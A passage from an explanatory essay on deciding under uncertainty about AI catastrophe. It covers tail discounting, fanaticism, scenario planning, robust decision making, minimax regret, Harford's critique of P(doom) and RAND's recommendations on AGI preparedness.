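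The most promising repair is *tail discounting*. A planner orders the possible outcomes from worst to best, removes a fixed amount of probability from each end, and scales the rest back up to 100%. With 1% removed from each end, a 20% risk of catastrophe becomes 19/98, or 19.4%, whether it is listed as one case or split into forty. Kosonen thinks human extinction would probably still count under this method even if it were very unlikely, because there are reasonable chances of both better and worse futures.

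But tail discounting can lead a person to pay for something harmful. Suppose someone who uses it holds a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1. The other 2% of the time, the ticket has even odds of winning $1 or losing $1 million. The overall chance of losing the million is only 1%, so the holder ignores it and values the ticket at $1.

Suppose the ticket also lets the holder cancel the bet if it comes up. At that point the chance of losing would be 50%, so the holder would cancel and get nothing. Viewed in advance, the ticket then pays $1 with 98% probability and nothing otherwise, which tail discounting values at 99 cents. The holder would therefore pay half a cent to give up the right to cancel, and keep a 1% chance of losing a million dollars.

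Every approach seems to have some cost like this. According to a summary of Cibinel (2023), any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices or to preferences that go round in a circle, and letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, present a more general choice between three unattractive kinds of theory:

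- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- A timid theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Philosophers have not settled whether to accept fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff can be better than a modest payoff that is certain. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* says that the more we reflect on fanaticism, the stronger the conviction against it becomes. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) explores the arguments on both sides.

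#### Cut-offs in practice

A planner working on AI doesn't need to settle most of this dispute. Kosonen says that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe is too large to ignore, and AI forecasts give most scenarios a higher probability than that. Forty outcomes with a 0.5% chance each have little in common with Pascal's Mugging, because the chance that at least one happens is about the same as the chance of rolling a six with a die.

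Some people defend cut-offs for practical more than theoretical reasons. Two of them, Aven and Seif, call the de minimis principle a useful perspective for handling risk, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) reply to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* No planner has time to study everything, but a safer way to save time than using a cut-off is to group scenarios first and then drop the safeguards with the smallest expected benefits for their cost. If one safeguard would halve the risk from all forty cases, it removes ten percentage points of risk and clearly deserves attention. If every case needs a separate safeguard, each removes only a quarter of a point, and the planner may reasonably drop the expensive ones.

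### Planning without probabilities

Some planners prefer not to assign probabilities to scenarios. In *scenario planning*, they describe several plausible futures and ask how well each strategy would work in all of them. Convergence Analysis recommends this for AI because forecasts have been unreliable. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, for example, forecasts on Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, subject experts and skilled generalist forecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction from AI after months of debate.

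Planners can reach different conclusions if they test a strategy against whole scenarios rather than one uncertainty at a time. Someone might prefer AGI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, and also hope that alignment is easy. But if alignment is easy, AGI in five years might be better. A planner who considered arrival times separately from alignment difficulty would miss this.

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to test a plan in thousands of futures. The procedure runs in a loop:

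1. Analysts choose a plan and build a model of how it would perform under different assumptions.
2. They run the model with many combinations of assumptions.
3. They look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They change the plan to deal with those conditions and run the model again.

Suppose a government plans to test every AI model before its public release. Analysts simulate 10,000 futures, and the plan fails in 1,800 of them. In most of those failures, companies had already been using the model internally for months. The government could then require tests before internal use. The number of failures depends on the analysts' assumptions, so it doesn't show that the original plan had an 18% chance of failing. The method also needs a believable model of the system being simulated. Engineers have good models of reservoirs and power grids, but nobody has a comparable model of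 how AI might lead to catastrophe.

#### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* is a simpler rule. The regret of an option is the difference between its result and the best result possible in the same future. A planner finds the largest regret for each option and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The first three columns of numbers below show the percentage of the expected harm that each measure would prevent, depending on which threat is real.

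| Measure | Takeover | War | Something unlisted | Largest regret | Largest regret if sabotage is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard against takeover | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Safeguard against war | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| Broad measure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Sabotage of rivals' data centres | 70 | −40 | 0 | – | 90 |

This first comparison excludes the sabotage. If war is the real threat, the broad measure prevents 10% of the harm when the war safeguard would have prevented 50%, so the broad measure's regret is 40. Its regret is also 40 if the threat is takeover, and zero if it is something unlisted. Either targeted safeguard could lead to a regret of 50, so the rule favours the broad measure.

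Splitting takeover into a sudden version and a gradual one with the same numbers would duplicate a column without changing any regret, which is an advantage over giving every scenario equal weight. But the rule would still choose the broad measure if takeover were 90% likely, even though the takeover safeguard would then prevent 45% of the expected harm and the broad measure only 10%.

Adding an option that the rule rejects can also change which option it recommends. Suppose the government could sabotage its rivals' data centres, which would work well against takeover but make war more harmful. Sabotage has the largest regret of all, so the rule rejects it. But because sabotage works so well against takeover, including it raises the broad measure's largest regret to 60, and the rule now recommends the takeover safeguard even though neither measure has changed.

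#### The forecasters' objection

A forecaster could object that these methods only hide the probabilities. A team that includes war and leaves out an alien invasion has already judged war more likely. Minimax regret then ignores how likely each listed scenario is, so adding a far-fetched one can determine the choice. Convergence Analysis accepts part of this objection. Since a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, planners have to decide which group is more likely.

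Planners can reply that they need much less precision than a forecaster tries to provide. Someone choosing between the takeover safeguard and the broad measure only has to judge whether takeover's share is above 20%. People who put it at 30% and 80% can agree on the safeguard without settling their disagreement. Robust decision making can bring in probabilities after analysts have found the conditions in which a plan fails. Decision-makers then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify a different plan. The planners' reply is a good one when most people are on the same side of the threshold, but it doesn't help a group whose estimates range from 10% to 30%.

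### Harford's criticism of a single number

In October 2026, the economist and writer Tim Harford criticised the habit of reducing the whole subject of AI risk to one probability, often called P(doom), in *The problem with P(doom)*. He was responding to a message by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly.

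Harford's main objection is that even an accurate number might not help anyone decide what to do. He retells a story from the planning expert Kees van der Heijden about a mainframe manufacturer. Its planners had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had not thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, the company would have made the wrong machines.

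P(doom) has the same limitation. Ana and Ben both put the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, but a safeguard that halves the risk of takeover would prevent 45% of catastrophes by Ben's estimates and only 8% by Ana's. The 25% alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

The total is still useful for deciding how much to spend on AI risk compared with other problems. If the safeguard prevents 45% of catastrophes, it lowers the risk by about 11 percentage points for someone who first put it at 25%, and by less than one point for someone who first put it at 2%. Harford worries that attention to AI distracts people from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. To judge whether it does, people need some idea of how the totals compare.

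### Concentrating on a few scenarios or preparing broadly

Planners who concentrate on a few scenarios can work out in detail who would notice the first signs, who has the authority to respond and what equipment they would need. They can then rehearse the response and learn from what goes wrong. A general plan to prepare for anything doesn't assign anyone a specific task. Convergence Analysis similarly argues, in discussing *theories of victory* (descriptions of how humanity might avoid catastrophe), that it is easier to design a strategy to reach one good outcome than to avoid a whole set of bad ones.

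Sarma and colleagues report that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that also work well in easier ones. This is a reason to consider how demanding a scenario is, as well as how likely it is, when choosing which ones to prepare for.

The main argument for breadth is that the chosen scenario may be the wrong one. A planner who thinks takeover accounts for 40% of catastrophes expects a safeguard that halves the risk of takeover to prevent 20 catastrophes out of 100. If the right share was 10%, the safeguard prevents only 5. The broad measure prevents 10 whatever the shares are, so people who disagree about them can still agree on its value. Dana, Eli and Fay each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two. Each of them expects a safeguard for their own scenario to prevent 40 catastrophes, a safeguard for someone else's to prevent 5, and the broad measure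 to prevent 10, which makes the broad measure everyone's second choice. If they averaged their estimates, each scenario would get one third and every targeted safeguard would appear to prevent about 17. They would then choose one that two of them consider the worst use of the money.

A planner can also delay part of the choice and fund research first. If research could reveal which scenario was coming in time to halve its probability, the planner could prevent 50 catastrophes out of 100 in every case.

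| Division of probability | Best measure without the research | Prevented without it | Most that the research could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scenario with 90% | Targeted | 45 | 5 |
| One with 40%, twelve with 5% | Targeted | 20 | 30 |
| Twenty with 5% | Broad | 10 | 40 |

Information is worth more to someone who spreads their probability across many unlikely outcomes, because they have more to learn. It is also likely to be harder to get, since evidence that separates one scenario from nineteen others is rarer than evidence for or against a single leading one. Real research would provide only part of the information's value, and money spent on it would not be available for safeguards.

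### RAND's recommendations

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of AGI to choose which scenarios to prepare for, instead of building plans around one best estimate. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They pick situations that are plausible, would have serious consequences and require preparation. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AI the same way, including for scenarios in which AGI arrives soon.

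They separate measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on a particular timeline. The first group, which is broad in the sense used above, includes technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. The second group includes strict safety requirements in the near future, which make sense if AGI is close, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense if it isn't. Decision-makers should state openly which timeline they are assuming and revisit that assumption as evidence arrives.

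The right time to act also varies with the subject:

- Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do, even before anyone releases them. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists.
- Support for research and innovation should continue whatever the forecasts are, because talent and infrastructure take years to build.
- Help for workers can respond to job losses and wage changes once they appear, but governments have to set up the programmes beforehand.

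Sarma and colleagues ask for concrete signs that would make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn against responding automatically when such signs appear. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The two pieces of advice are compatible if planners commit only to reviewing their plans when a sign appears, though this leaves open what happens if they review the plans and change nothing.

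The recommendations still leave people to weigh the harms of acting early against those of acting late. Many people argue for preparing early because being unprepared for AGI would be much worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues take this argument seriously but note that, pushed to extremes, it could justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. Badly designed rules could also protect large companies from competitors and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted. People who accept the same forecast may weigh these harms differently.

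Timing also limits the advice. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their recommended preparations might not be ready by then. They advise starting immediately and prioritizing whatever can be done quickly. On that timeline, a broad measure that takes ten years to build would come too late, so a narrow safeguard that works next year could be the better choice even if it addresses an unlikely scenario.
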